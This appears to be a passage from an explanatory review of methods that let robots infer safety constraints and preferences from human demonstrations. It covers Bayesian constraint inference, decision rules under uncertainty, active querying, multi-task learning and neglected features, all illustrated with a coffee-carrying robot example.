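In a simulated navigation task, a point mass had to avoid an orange region with a penalty of 10 and a red one with a penalty of 100. PBICRL identified the two features that were constraints, even without margins. An otherwise similar method without the yes/no entries also penalised features that weren't constraints. Adding margins brought PBICRL's penalties considerably closer to the true values. In a similar task with a simulated robot arm, planning with PBICRL's weights produced safer motions than planning with the other method's.

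Papadimitriou and Brown also hid a line that two simulated walking robots were not supposed to cross, at position 8 for a half-cheetah and position 10 for an ant. They compared PBICRL with inverse constraint learning (ICL), which alternates between training a policy and updating the constraint.

| Simulated body | Method | Mean squared error in the line's position | Running time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
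| Half-cheetah | ICL | 69.74 | 344 |
| Half-cheetah | PBICRL | 0.073 | 55 |
| Ant | ICL | 103.37 | 378 |
| Ant | PBICRL | 0.20 | 53 |

PBICRL's typical error was therefore less than half a unit. ICL's was about 8 units for the half-cheetah and 10 for the ant, because it tended to place the line near the robot's starting point.

This comparison overstates PBICRL's advantage in learning from demonstrations alone. PBICRL received 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations with labels, while ICL received 200 supposedly good ones, some of which violated the constraint. The labels gave PBICRL information that ICL had to infer. For a coffee-carrying robot, someone would also have to produce the bad demonstrations, perhaps with an empty cup or in simulation.

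### Posteriors for continuous states

A yes/no vector needs a finite list of states, but a robot arm's joint angles vary continuously. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces the vector with a neural network in variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL). For any state and action, the network outputs a probability distribution over feasibility, which ranges from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed).

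The distribution is a Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both have a mean of 0.5, but the first is flat from 0 to 1 and the second is concentrated near 0.5. A single feasibility score of 0.5 would not show this difference. Training rewards the network for making the demonstrations probable and penalises it for moving away from a prior Beta distribution. The prior keeps the learned constraint from growing larger than the demonstrations require.

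VICRL approximates the posterior instead of sampling from it, so its spread can be too narrow, as AVRIL's was for rewards. The benchmark measures how often each method's policy violates the constraint and how much reward it collects before the first violation. Neither measure shows whether the network is right 90% of the time when it gives a limit a 90% probability. Anyone who plans to rely on the spread should test this separately in a simulator where the true constraint is known.

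### Choosing an action when the limit is uncertain

Three decision rules can produce different behaviour from the same posterior. Suppose the robot can carry the cup through a gap 20 cm from the laptop, or take a detour that stays at least 40 cm away. Each centimetre inside the person's limit is as bad as 20 cm of extra travel. After the passes at 22, 25 and 31 cm, there is a 45% chance under the strict model that the gap is too close.

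A robot that minimises expected cost averages the cost over every possible limit. The gap falls short of the limit by 0.5 cm on average, counting zero when it is wide enough, so its expected penalty equals about 10 cm of travel. The robot takes the gap if the detour is more than 10 cm longer. It shouldn't plan for the mean limit of 18.7 cm, because the 20 cm gap has no penalty at that limit. Ramachandran and Amir's result about planning for the mean applies to the mean reward, which differs here from the reward at the mean limit because the penalty isn't linear in the limit.

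A robot can instead guard against unlikely but bad outcomes by comparing its options at the edge of the worst 5% of cases. At that edge, the limit is 21.8 cm and going through the gap would intrude by 1.8 cm. That is as bad as 37 cm of travel, so the robot takes the gap only if the detour is more than 37 cm longer.

The third rule is to treat the 95th percentile of the limit, again 21.8 cm, as a hard constraint. The robot then never takes the 20 cm gap, however long the detour.

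| Rule | Takes the 20 cm gap if the detour is longer by |
|---|---|
| Minimise expected cost | more than 10 cm |
| Guard against the worst 5% | more than 37 cm |
| Treat the 95th percentile as a hard limit | never |

The percentile rule is the closest match to a hard constraint, so it suits contact with something fragile or hot. Minimising expected cost works better for a mild preference, where an occasional intrusion of half a centimetre hardly matters.

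Comparing a policy's average and bad outcomes can also expose a poor policy that looks good on average. Brown, Coleman and colleagues tested this on Atari games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), using Bayesian REX, which infers a posterior over rewards from ranked demonstrations. As *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) explains, learning from preferences avoids the repeated planning of standard Bayesian IRL, so Bayesian REX could draw 200,000 reward functions from the posterior.

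For each policy, Brown and colleagues calculated the expected return under these reward functions and the 5% value at risk, which is the return the policy falls below under only 5% of them. In the game Breakout, one policy never released the ball, so it could never score. Its expected return under the posterior was high, but its value at risk was much lower than that of the weakest of four partly trained players. The policy trained on the single most probable reward also had a high expected return but was even riskier. A robot that compared only expected returns could have chosen either policy.

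*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a percentile rule to continuous states. The user chooses a confidence level, and the method returns a constraint that should be at least as strict as the true one with that probability. It models the feasibility of a whole trajectory with a Beta distribution and scores the trajectory by a low percentile of that distribution. For example, Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, but at 95% confidence they give scores of about 0.57 and 0.73. The network outputs larger Beta parameters as it receives more demonstrations, so the constraint loosens as evidence accumulates that a trajectory is allowed.

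A percentile rule can be too lenient on a map of many states if the robot checks each state separately. If a path crosses 20 states, each with an independent 5% chance of being forbidden, the chance that at least one is forbidden is 64%. The robot can instead check the entire path against each map sampled by BICRL and count the maps in which it enters a forbidden state. Checking whole paths also accounts for states that are usually forbidden together, such as neighbouring cells under the same laptop.

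The rule can also be too strict. In the example with three routes, C has a 52% chance of being forbidden, mostly because its prior was 50%. A robot that requires 95% confidence that a route is safe would rule out A and C and could only repeat B. Unless its prior treats most of the table as safe, a cautious robot avoids nearly every place that nobody has visited.

### Deciding when to stop collecting demonstrations

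The robot can also use the posterior to judge whether more demonstrations would help. In the distance example, the 90% interval for the limit runs from 3.4 to 21.5 cm after the 22 cm pass alone and from 12.1 to 21.8 cm after all three passes. If the closest approach stays at 22 cm, the robot needs about 15 passes to be 95% sure that the limit is within 2 cm of that distance. In the strict model, extra passes never raise the upper end of the interval above 22 cm, so they mainly help the robot decide whether it is worth asking for permission to go closer.

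For tasks with many features, a designer can base the stopping rule on performance. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the regret of the robot's policy as

regret = (best value − robot's value) / (best value − random policy's value).

A regret of 0 means the policy is optimal for the person's reward, and 1 means it is no better than acting at random. The robot doesn't know that reward, so it calculates the policy's regret under each reward in a sample from the posterior. It stops asking for demonstrations once it is, for example, 95% confident that the policy's regret is below 0.1.

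The robot also has to account for its finite sample. With 100 sampled rewards, the 95th smallest regret could easily be below the true 95th percentile. Trinh and colleagues therefore use the binomial distribution to choose a regret further up the sorted list, in this case the 99th. If the samples are independent, this regret is at or above the true percentile with at least 95% probability.

They tested the rule on a grid, a driving task, a simulated lunar lander and a robot that had to avoid lava. One alternative stopped when the policy hadn't changed for several demonstrations. It often stopped too early in the grid and driving tasks, because a run of similar demonstrations can leave a bad policy unchanged. A second alternative set some demonstrations aside to check the policy. It was about as accurate as the new rule but needed more demonstrations, because the robot couldn't learn from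 the ones set aside. In the grid and driving tasks, the new rule was almost always right about when to stop and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the second alternative.

Earlier mathematical guarantees are far too conservative to use as stopping rules. Trinh and colleagues calculate that the bound from Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper would require 1,624,056 demonstrations to guarantee a regret below 0.1 in their grids, and 64,963 even for a regret of 0.5.

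Eleven people then tried the rules through an online interface for the grid and driving tasks. With the new rule, they had to demonstrate actions in 22% of the grid's states and 25% of the driving task's, compared with 45% to 69% under the alternatives. They rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. They made mistakes in 14% of their grid demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations. In simulations, the robot stopped too early in fewer than 5% of cases until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

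Regret is probably the wrong quantity to measure for a safety limit, because a policy with low overall regret can still sometimes pass too close to the laptop. The same procedure would work with the probability that a planned path breaks the limit instead. Any such rule also assumes that the robot and the person use the same features. If they don't, the posterior can become narrow around the wrong answer.

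### Asking for the demonstration that would help most

People choose demonstrations to complete the task, so many demonstrations repeat what the robot has already learned. If every route crosses the far side of the table, a hundred demonstrations reveal little about the laptop's near edge. The robot can learn faster by choosing where the next demonstration starts and ends.

Trinh and colleagues adapt an idea from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). For each state, the robot estimates how much worse than optimal its policy might be from there, using the 95th percentile over the posterior. It then requests a demonstration from the state where this estimate is largest. In the grid and driving tasks, this method needed demonstrations from about 13% fewer states than random choice did. The reduction might be smaller with real people, who seem to choose more informative demonstrations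 than a random sampler does.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents GP-ACL, a method for continuous spaces. It uses a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions that gives an estimate and a variance at every point. Here, the unknown function is positive inside the forbidden region, negative outside and zero on the boundary. The KKT conditions show where the boundary constrains a demonstration and which way the boundary faces there. GP-ACL fits the Gaussian process to these points, so the variance is larger far from them.

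The method repeats the following steps:

1. Draw several possible boundaries from the posterior.
2. On each one, find the point where the variance is largest.
3. Move a short way from that point into the region that this boundary treats as forbidden.
4. From there, search outwards in opposite directions for a start and a goal that are probably safe.
5. Request a demonstration between them and add the result to the data.

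Since the start and goal are on opposite sides of the suspected obstacle, the shortest safe route between them should bend tightly around it near the uncertain point. The robot doesn't know the obstacle's shape in advance, so GP-ACL searches along two lines, one suited to places where the obstacle bulges outwards and the other to places where it curves inwards.

Qiu and colleagues compared GP-ACL with a version that chose starts and goals at random, measuring how often each learned map misclassified points as safe or unsafe.

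| Simulated robot and obstacle | Error with random queries | Error with GP-ACL |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first shape | 2.1% | 0.04% |
| Unicycle, second shape | 0.9% | 0% |
| Unicycle, third shape | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass shape | 5.8% | 0.8% |

For the unicycle, most of the improvement was near the obstacles' edges. An efficient robot often travels close to those edges, so the small overall percentages understate how much errors there matter.

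Qiu and colleagues also tested a seven-joint arm, in simulation and with a physical obstacle. In this work, a false positive is a safe configuration that the robot marks as unsafe, and a false negative is an unsafe one that it marks as safe. GP-ACL produced fewer of both than random queries did. The paper shows this in plots but gives no error rates for the arm, because it is hard to sample a seven-dimensional space well enough to estimate them. The result supports choosing queries this way, but it doesn't establish how often the arm would treat a collision as safe. A safety test would need to report the two rates separately, because a false positive limits where the arm can move, while a false negative could send it into the obstacle.

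An optimiser generated the demonstrations in these experiments by finding smooth, short paths around the known obstacle. People leave more room around obstacles, and the robot would have to estimate how much, as in the distance example. The queries can also be unsafe. The experiments required only a 55% probability of safety for most start and goal points, and allowed some starting points with a probability as low as 30%. When a person is guiding the arm, the robot should show the proposed start and goal before it moves, so that the person can reject them. The robot could also infer from a rejection that at least one of the two points is probably off limits.

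## Separating the safety rule from the goal of the task

Nearly all methods for finding forbidden regions assume the goal is known, such as taking the shortest path. A robot in someone's home rarely has such exact information. When a person takes a wide path around a laptop, the robot has to infer both the person's goal and which safety rule, if any, they were following.

### Two explanations for one detour

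Suppose a person can move a cup across the table through the middle, past the laptop, or along the front edge, which is longer. They choose the front edge. They may want a short route but have a rule against passing the laptop. Or they may have no rule but find it uncomfortable to lean over the middle of the table, so they would accept up to 0.5 of extra length to avoid it. The table below shows what each kind of person would do in three tasks.

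| Task | Length through the middle | Length along the front edge | Short route plus laptop rule | Comfort and no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.3 | Front edge | Front edge |
| Second, with a longer way round | 1.0 | 1.8 | Front edge | Middle, past the laptop |
| Third, with the laptop on the front edge | 1.0 | 1.3 | Middle | Front edge, past the laptop |

Both explanations fit the first task, and repeating it doesn't help distinguish them, because a strong enough dislike of leaning would explain never going through the middle as well as a rule would. The other two tasks do distinguish them, and they show that wrongly inferring a preference for comfort is the worse mistake. It leads the robot to carry coffee past the laptop, while wrongly inferring a rule only makes its route less convenient.

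A safety rule can keep a robot from learning a person's exact goal, even if the robot is given the rule. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two actions, which could be a quick route and a slow one. The person values the quick route 2 units more but may take it on at most 75% of runs. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, they would take it on 88% of runs without the limit, so with the limit they take it on exactly 75%. A robot given the limit can infer only that the difference in value is at least 1.1, since any larger difference also leads to 75%. If the robot isn't given the limit, it infers a difference of 1.1 and will take the quick route too rarely once the limit no longer applies.

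The paper proves that a limit causes this ambiguity whenever the demonstrator is at that limit. It also proves that a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer to any new limit and to slightly different dynamics only if the robot has recovered it exactly, apart from a constant. This is possible if the designer describes the goal with a few features that cannot reproduce the safety cost, and some other conditions hold. The first tabletop task does not meet the condition on features, because leaning over the middle and passing the laptop always happen on the same route.

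*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that most researchers avoid the problem by assuming a known reward. A more cautious approach is to let the robot report that it can't tell. The method in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* can do this for any point, even when the cost weights are unknown. It assumes the point is safe and checks whether any combination of weights and constraint still satisfies the KKT conditions. If none does, the point is certainly unsafe. The reverse test finds points that are certainly safe, and all other points are "unsure". After the first task, places near the laptop would probably stay unsure if leaning is one of the cost features. The designer still has to supply the form of the cost.

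### One rule shared by several tasks

A kitchen robot shouldn't break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for learning a shared rule like this from demonstrations of several tasks. The method assumes that the robot knows the reward for each task and that the rule and the dynamics are the same in every task.

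Their method is a game between a player that chooses policies and a player that chooses the safety cost g. For K tasks, it solves

max over g of Σₖ { max over λₖ, min over πₖ of [J(π_E,k, rₖ − λₖg) − J(πₖ, rₖ − λₖg)] }.

As in the single-task version, J is a policy's expected total and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. Every task has its own multiplier λ, but they all share g. The algorithm plays the game in rounds:

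1. Start with a guess at g.
2. For each task, train a policy that earns as much reward as it can while keeping its total safety cost at or below zero.
3. Consider only the safety costs under which every demonstrator stays within the limit. Among these, choose the one that charges the trained policies most compared with the demonstrators.
4. Repeat, and keep the g that works best on demonstrations set aside for checking.

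With a single task, this game tends to produce a constraint that forbids too much. Training usually keeps some randomness in the policy, so the policy occasionally visits every place it can reach. The second player can then increase the difference in step 3 by forbidding every place that the demonstrator didn't visit.

Demonstrations of more tasks help because each one eliminates some of the possible rules. After someone carries the cup along the front edge, the rule might be "never leave the front edge", "never cross the middle" or "stay away from the laptop". If someone else fetches a spoon from the back of the table, that eliminates the first. If a third person carries a plate through the middle while the laptop is at the far end, that eliminates the second.

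Identifying the rule completely this way would take an enormous variety of tasks. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many distinct demonstrator policies as there are state–action pairs, if the rule actually limits what each demonstrator does. That would be 400 policies for a grid of 100 cells with four actions. They consider this unrealistic and prove a weaker guarantee instead. If the training tasks are a large enough random sample, the robot will be nearly as safe as the demonstrators on average over tasks of the same kind. It could still break the rule every time on a rare task.

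Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to cross a maze. The ant could walk through the walls, but each step inside one broke the hidden rule. From demonstrations of one task, the method inferred walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the experiment's ten tasks. Learning a separate rule from each task and averaging the ten rules, or taking their maximum, also failed. When the method used all ten tasks together, it recovered most of the maze, and its policies matched the demonstrators' reward and safety after a single round.

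In easier tests with one task, the method recovered a speed limit and a boundary line, but only after the researchers restricted the rule to the relevant measurements, such as speed. These tests used three random seeds.

The method takes the goal as given, so it doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the first table. If the reward leaves out a dislike of leaning, that dislike would still look like a rule until some task takes a demonstrator through the middle. The learned rule also includes states from which failure is unavoidable, because the method uses the game that *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* analyses.

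### Staying between behaviours known to be safe

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, drop the assumption that the robot knows the demonstrators' goals. Their method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), requires the demonstrators to obey the same limits, but their goals may differ and the method does not try to infer them.

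Let φ(π) be the average feature totals of a policy π, and suppose each safety limit has the form a·φ(π) ≤ d, where the robot knows neither the weights a nor the budget d. Now take a new policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals, with weights p₁, p₂, … that are never negative and add up to 1. Then

a·φ(π) = p₁ a·φ(π₁) + p₂ a·φ(π₂) + … ≤ p₁d + p₂d + … = d.

The new policy therefore meets every limit that all the demonstrators met. The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the demonstrators' totals, the shape a rubber band would make around them on a plot.

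An invented example has two features, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a bystander. Three people's runs have average totals of (0.1, 0.7), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), so the hull is a triangle. The robot doesn't know the true limit, which is that the two totals may add up to at most 0.9.

| New plan | Laptop | Bystander | Inside the triangle | Meets the true limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly close to each | 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
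| Closer to both | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | No |
| Far from both | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |

CoCoRL turns the sides of the triangle into three limits and gives them to an ordinary constrained planner, which can pursue any new goal within them. The planner rejects even the plan that stays far from both, because nothing in the data shows that less closeness is always safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, no set larger than the triangle, the demonstrations' convex hull, is guaranteed to be safe. A designer who knows that keeping away is harmless can add (0, 0) to the demonstrations by hand.

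The guarantee depends on the limit being linear in the features. Suppose the only feature is the cup's sideways position as it passes the laptop. One person passes 30 cm to the left (−30) and another 30 cm to the right (+30). The hull then includes 0, which is directly over the laptop, although neither person passed there. A feature that counts the instants spent within 30 cm of the laptop avoids this problem. Both people score 0, so the hull contains only 0, and the robot must never enter that zone. If the count were positive, the guarantee would cover only the average count.

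The robot must also estimate the averages from recordings. For two features, one limit, three demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's bound requires about 4,100 recordings per person for the robot to be 95% sure of exceeding the limit by no more than 0.1. Far fewer would be enough if people move consistently, but a hull built from one recording per person has no such guarantee.

Lindner and colleagues explain why ordinary IRL is a poor substitute. When the best policy under a limit has to randomise, as with the coin toss between routes A and B, a reward learned by IRL can make an unsafe policy look just as good. They also prove that one penalty shared by all tasks sometimes can't explain two demonstrators with different goals. Kim and colleagues reply that this second result doesn't apply to their method, because each task in their game has its own multiplier.

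In grids of 100 cells, the demonstrators had different goals but shared limits on how often they could visit ten of the cells. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently produced safe policies and approached the best safe reward as it received more demonstrations. Three versions of IRL produced unsafe policies, including one that was given the demonstrators' rewards. An idealised imitator, which picked the best of the demonstrators' own policies, matched CoCoRL until the dynamics changed, and then became unsafe.

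The second test used a simulated road junction. The demonstrations included only left and right turns, and the car then had to go straight. In another version, it learned among cautious drivers and then faced aggressive ones. CoCoRL's policies stayed safe in both cases and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, the planner sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car waited at the junction. IRL's policies mostly avoided crashes but broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely, especially when the goal changed. This test used only five random seeds.

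Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL only replays what the demonstrators did and so can't generalise. This is a fair description when every state–action pair is its own feature, and the grid results support it, since the imitator scored the same as CoCoRL. It is less fair when there are only a few features, because very different motions can have the same feature totals. At the junction, the car drove straight on although no demonstration showed this, and it far outperformed the imitator. The objection is strongest when there are few demonstrations and the hull is small.

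### Rules that hold for part of a task

A cup of coffee has to stay level while someone carries it, but not while they pour it. A method that looks for one rule covering the whole demonstration would miss this difference. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2019) divides a single demonstration into segments and infers a sub-goal and a local rule for each.

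The sub-goal is a state that the stretch leads to. The local rule keeps certain features within a band,

|φ − average φ during the stretch| ≤ ζ,

where ζ is a tolerance that the researchers tune. The features in their tool-handling tasks include the tool's distance from the centreline of a pipe, its angle to the pipe, and whether the two are touching. If the angle barely changes while a clamp slides along a pipe, alignment becomes part of the rule for that stretch.

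The robot doesn't know in advance how many stretches there are, so the method uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that leaves the number open. (This is what "nonparametric" means here.) Suppose the robot has assigned nine instants, six to one stretch and three to another. The prior probability that a tenth instant belongs to each is

6/(9 + η), 3/(9 + η), and η/(9 + η) for a new stretch.

With η = 1, these probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. With η = 10, a new stretch has a probability of 53%, so the method tends to find more stretches. The robot multiplies the prior by the probability of the person's action at that instant under each stretch's sub-goal and rule. A sampler then alternates between reassigning the instants and choosing new sub-goals and rules. To keep this manageable, each stretch either uses the bands for all the features that stayed consistent or has no rule.

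Park and colleagues gave the method one simulated demonstration of a clamp passing along a straight pipe. They then tested it from 100 random starting positions on each of four pipes. Their method extends an earlier one, listed in the table, that learns only sub-goals. The ranges in the table cover a low and a high value of η.

| Source of the plan | Straight pipe | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
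|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward written by hand | 100% | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 99% | 100% | 39% | 0% |
| Sub-goals only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sub-goals and local rules | 100% | 100% | 97–98% | 95–98% |

The learned rule transfers to a bent pipe because its features describe the clamp relative to the pipe. Adding more sub-goals to the earlier method didn't help, since sub-goals copied from a straight pipe contain no information about bends. A physical robot arm also passed a clamp along a pipe with several bends and put a screwdriver into a pegboard, though the paper doesn't report success rates for these tasks.

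Because the method learns from a single demonstration, the robot may mistake a coincidence for a rule. If the person happens to carry the cup 20 cm above the table all the way, the robot may treat that height as required. The bands also have an upper limit as well as a lower one, so someone who stays about 30 cm from the laptop teaches the robot to stay about 30 cm away, not at least 30 cm away. Such bands are better suited to alignment, where a deviation in either direction is a mistake, than to keeping a distance. A second demonstration at a different height or distance would expose either error.

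### Demonstrators with different priorities

People in the same home may want different things from the same task while following the same rules. In May 2026, Shah and colleagues proposed multi-objective constraint inference (MOCI), which learns several sets of preference weights and one shared forbidden set from a mixture of unlabelled demonstrations. The user chooses the number of demonstrator types, K.

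MOCI alternates between estimating which type of demonstrator produced each demonstration and updating its model. To illustrate the first step with the three routes past the laptop, suppose one type cares only about a route's length, the other cares only about how close it comes to the laptop, and both types are equally common. The first type takes route B with probability 0.18 and the second with probability 0.27, so MOCI assigns 40% of a demonstration of B to the first type and 60% to the second. It assigns 99% of a demonstration of route A to the first type.

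MOCI then adjusts each type's weights to fit its share of the demonstrations. Finally, it adds forbidden states one at a time with Scobee and Sastry's greedy search, but it scores each state by how much banning it improves the fit across all types together. If demonstrators of the length-only type often avoid a short route, the other type's dislike of that route can't explain their detours, so a ban becomes more plausible.

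In a test on a 36-cell grid, one type of demonstrator preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. From ten demonstrations by each type, MOCI inferred that water was forbidden and identified the main preferences. It also classified as forbidden several ordinary cells that no demonstrator had visited. On a 25-cell grid, the mean squared error in its constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single, known reward.

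Modelling two types seems to have contributed little to this result. Shah and colleagues reran MOCI on 50 mixed datasets with K set to 1, which fits a single set of weights to everyone. The error was 0.027, against 0.023 with K set to 2, and both varied by more than 0.03 across datasets. MOCI therefore probably outperforms the earlier methods because it learns the reward instead of assuming it. Modelling two types might matter more when their preferences conflict near a forbidden region, but these tests don't show that.

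MOCI can't distinguish a rule from a dislike that everyone shares. If everyone in the household finds it awkward to lean over the middle of the table, MOCI may treat the middle as forbidden. It also assumes that everyone follows the same rules. Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Qiao and colleagues for demonstrators who obey different constraints. The method sorts the demonstrations by person and learns a separate constraint for each. That would suit a home where one person lets the robot carry coffee over their own laptop and another does not.

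### When a demonstration breaks the rule

All four methods assume that the demonstrations are safe, and a single unsafe one can badly distort the inferred constraints. In Scobee and Sastry's search, a state can never be forbidden if even one demonstration enters it. MOCI has the same weakness, so if one person enters a state by mistake, it stays allowed for everyone.

In CoCoRL, a bad demonstration enlarges the hull. Suppose a fourth person in the two-feature example is careless and averages (0.9, 0.9). The hull's area grows from 0.18 to 0.48, and the hull now includes the plan at (0.5, 0.5), which breaks the true limit. The robot would treat this plan as safe even though nobody demonstrated it.

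The multi-task game discards any safety cost under which a demonstrator exceeds the limit, so if one person breaks the true rule, the game discards that rule. The single-task version tolerates violations better because it sets the limit to the demonstrator's own total safety cost. But the robot then only has to be as safe as the person, so if the person brushes against the laptop on 2% of runs, the robot may do the same. Clumsy demonstrations that don't break the rule are less of a problem. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the demonstrator's actions, the learned rule was no longer exact, but the policy got a higher reward than the demonstrator and was just as safe.

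Park and colleagues' method has only one recording, so it cannot compare recordings. If the clamp scrapes the pipe partway along, contact is no longer consistent over that stretch, and the method may leave it out of the rule.

The Bayesian sampler of Papadimitriou and colleagues can tolerate an occasional mistake in the demonstrations, but it requires a known reward. When the reward is unknown, a practical check is to remove each demonstration in turn and see how much the learned rule changes. In the CoCoRL example, removing the careless person's demonstration shrinks the hull by more than half. Removing a safe but unusual demonstration can have a similar effect, so the robot should show the recording to a person before discarding it.

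## When the person neglects a feature while demonstrating

Someone concentrating on keeping a full cup upright may pass a laptop at 10 cm in one demonstration and 40 cm in the next, even if they strongly object to the robot carrying coffee over the keyboard. Discarding one bad demonstration doesn't help, because the person neglected the distance to the laptop in all of them. The robot has a feature for that distance (a missing feature is a separate problem), but the demonstrations contain little information about how much weight to give it.

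Learning methods usually take such variation to mean that the person is indifferent to the feature. *Learning Context-Adaptive Task Constraints for Robotic Manipulation* (2020), for example, gives a small weight to any constraint that varies a lot between demonstrations. *Shades of Success* (2026) still relies on consistency across demonstrations to identify what matters. *Analytical-stochastic model of motor difficulty for three-dimensional manipulation tasks* offers some support from movement science, reviewing evidence that people's movements vary mostly in ways that don't affect the task.

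However, the inference assumes that people attend to everything they care about. This is hard to do while moving a robot, since a person watching the gripper is probably not watching the laptop. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) found that demonstrators' gaze shifts more towards monitoring the controls when the device restricts their body or view.

### A rationality parameter for each feature

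The usual choice model has a single β, so it assumes that people are equally careful about everything. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

P(trajectory | θ, β) = exp(−Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ) / Z(θ, β).

A high βᵢ means the person reliably acts on their preference about feature i, and a βᵢ of 0 means the preference has no effect on what they do.

Suppose two routes differ only in their closeness to the laptop, which is 0.8 on the near route and 0.2 on the far one.

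| Weight on closeness | β for closeness | Probability of the far route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 89% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 50% |

The second person cares about the laptop but isn't paying attention to it, and the third doesn't care about it. The two behave identically. If the robot sees five near routes and five far ones and assumes a β of 5, it finds these choices about 113 times more probable under a weight of 0 than under 0.7. If it assumes a β of 0, it finds them equally probable under every weight.

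Fixing the length of θ was enough when there was a single β, but it can't separate each βᵢ from its θᵢ, and neither can more demonstrations of the same kind. High variation in a feature can show that the product βᵢθᵢ is small, but the robot needs another source of information to determine whether the person neglected the feature or doesn't care about it.

### How the robot finds the neglected feature

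Merker and colleagues' algorithm, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), uses variation to decide what to ask about:

1. Measure how much each feature's total varies across the first batch of demonstrations.
2. Compare this variance with what simulated demonstrators produce when they attend to the feature and when they ignore it.
3. Compute a probability for every possible set of neglected features and choose the most probable set.
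4. Tell the person which features the robot is uncertain about.
5. Collect new demonstrations in which the person considers those features.
6. Fit one set of weights to both batches, using different values of β for each.

The second step is necessary because a feature's variance means little by itself. For instance, height above the table may naturally vary less than distance from a person. The researchers simulate a demonstrator for every subset of the features, with a β of 80 on the features in the subset and 0 on the rest. Each demonstrator produces 20 demonstrations. They repeatedly draw ten of these, compute the variance of each feature, and fit a chi-squared distribution to the results.

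For example, suppose the distance to the laptop typically has a standard deviation of 5 cm in simulations where the demonstrator attends to it and 9 cm in simulations where they don't. With ten real demonstrations, a standard deviation of 8 cm favours neglect by about 14.5 to 1. At 7 cm the odds fall to 2.2 to 1, and at 6 cm they are 2.2 to 1 in favour of attention.

The robot multiplies the evidence from all the features. If the cup's tilt varies so little that it favours attention by 20 to 1, and all four combinations of attention and neglect start out equally likely, the probability is 89% that the person neglected only the laptop and 6% that they neglected nothing. Multiplying treats the features as independent. If the laptop sits next to the bystander, the two distances rise and fall together, and the robot counts much of the same evidence twice.

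### Fitting two batches with different attention

In the first batch, ASQ assigns a low β to the neglected features and a high β to the others. In the second batch it does the opposite, because the person has just been asked to concentrate on the neglected features. The researchers choose the low and high values by testing them on simulated feedback.

In the two-route example, suppose the person takes the far route in four of five new demonstrations, bringing its total to nine of fifteen. If the robot pools all fifteen and uses a β of 5 throughout, its best estimate of the laptop weight is 0.14. If it sets β for the laptop to 0 in the first batch, only the new demonstrations count and the estimate is 0.46. If the person had still split their choices evenly after the request, the estimate would have been zero, so the robot can in principle detect real indifference from the new batch.

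The two batches provide little evidence of how the person would trade closeness against tilt, because the model assumes that they attended to only one at a time. The ratio between the two weights depends on the assumption that the high β is the same in both batches. If the person followed the request about the laptop with unusual care, the weights would overstate how much the laptop matters to them relative to tilt.

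### Simulated tests

Merker and colleagues tested ASQ on a simulated seven-joint arm carrying a cup of coffee. The four features were the cup's distance from the laptop, its distance from a person, its height above the table and how upright it was. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two features, then gave up to five targeted demonstrations.

The researchers ranked a set of test trajectories by the learned reward, took the top 20, and calculated their average true reward as a fraction of the range across all the test trajectories. Whichever single feature the demonstrator ignored, ASQ beat two methods that asked about random features. It also beat them for all six pairs of ignored features, though by varying amounts. Ignoring height above the table did little harm, because trajectories that were good on the other three features often happened to be good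 on height too.

The next test added the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, none of which mattered to the demonstrator. Features that don't matter also vary widely, so variance alone would flag them. To prevent this, the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5.2, which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task and removed the others, which also reduced the number of possible sets from 256 to 16. With the filter, ASQ matched or beat the random methods in every case.

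The demonstrators in these tests followed the same choice model that the researchers used to build the reference distributions, and they either optimised each feature or ignored it completely. Real people give features partial attention, which can drift within a single motion, so the diagnosis is likely to be harder with them.

### Twelve people and a physical arm

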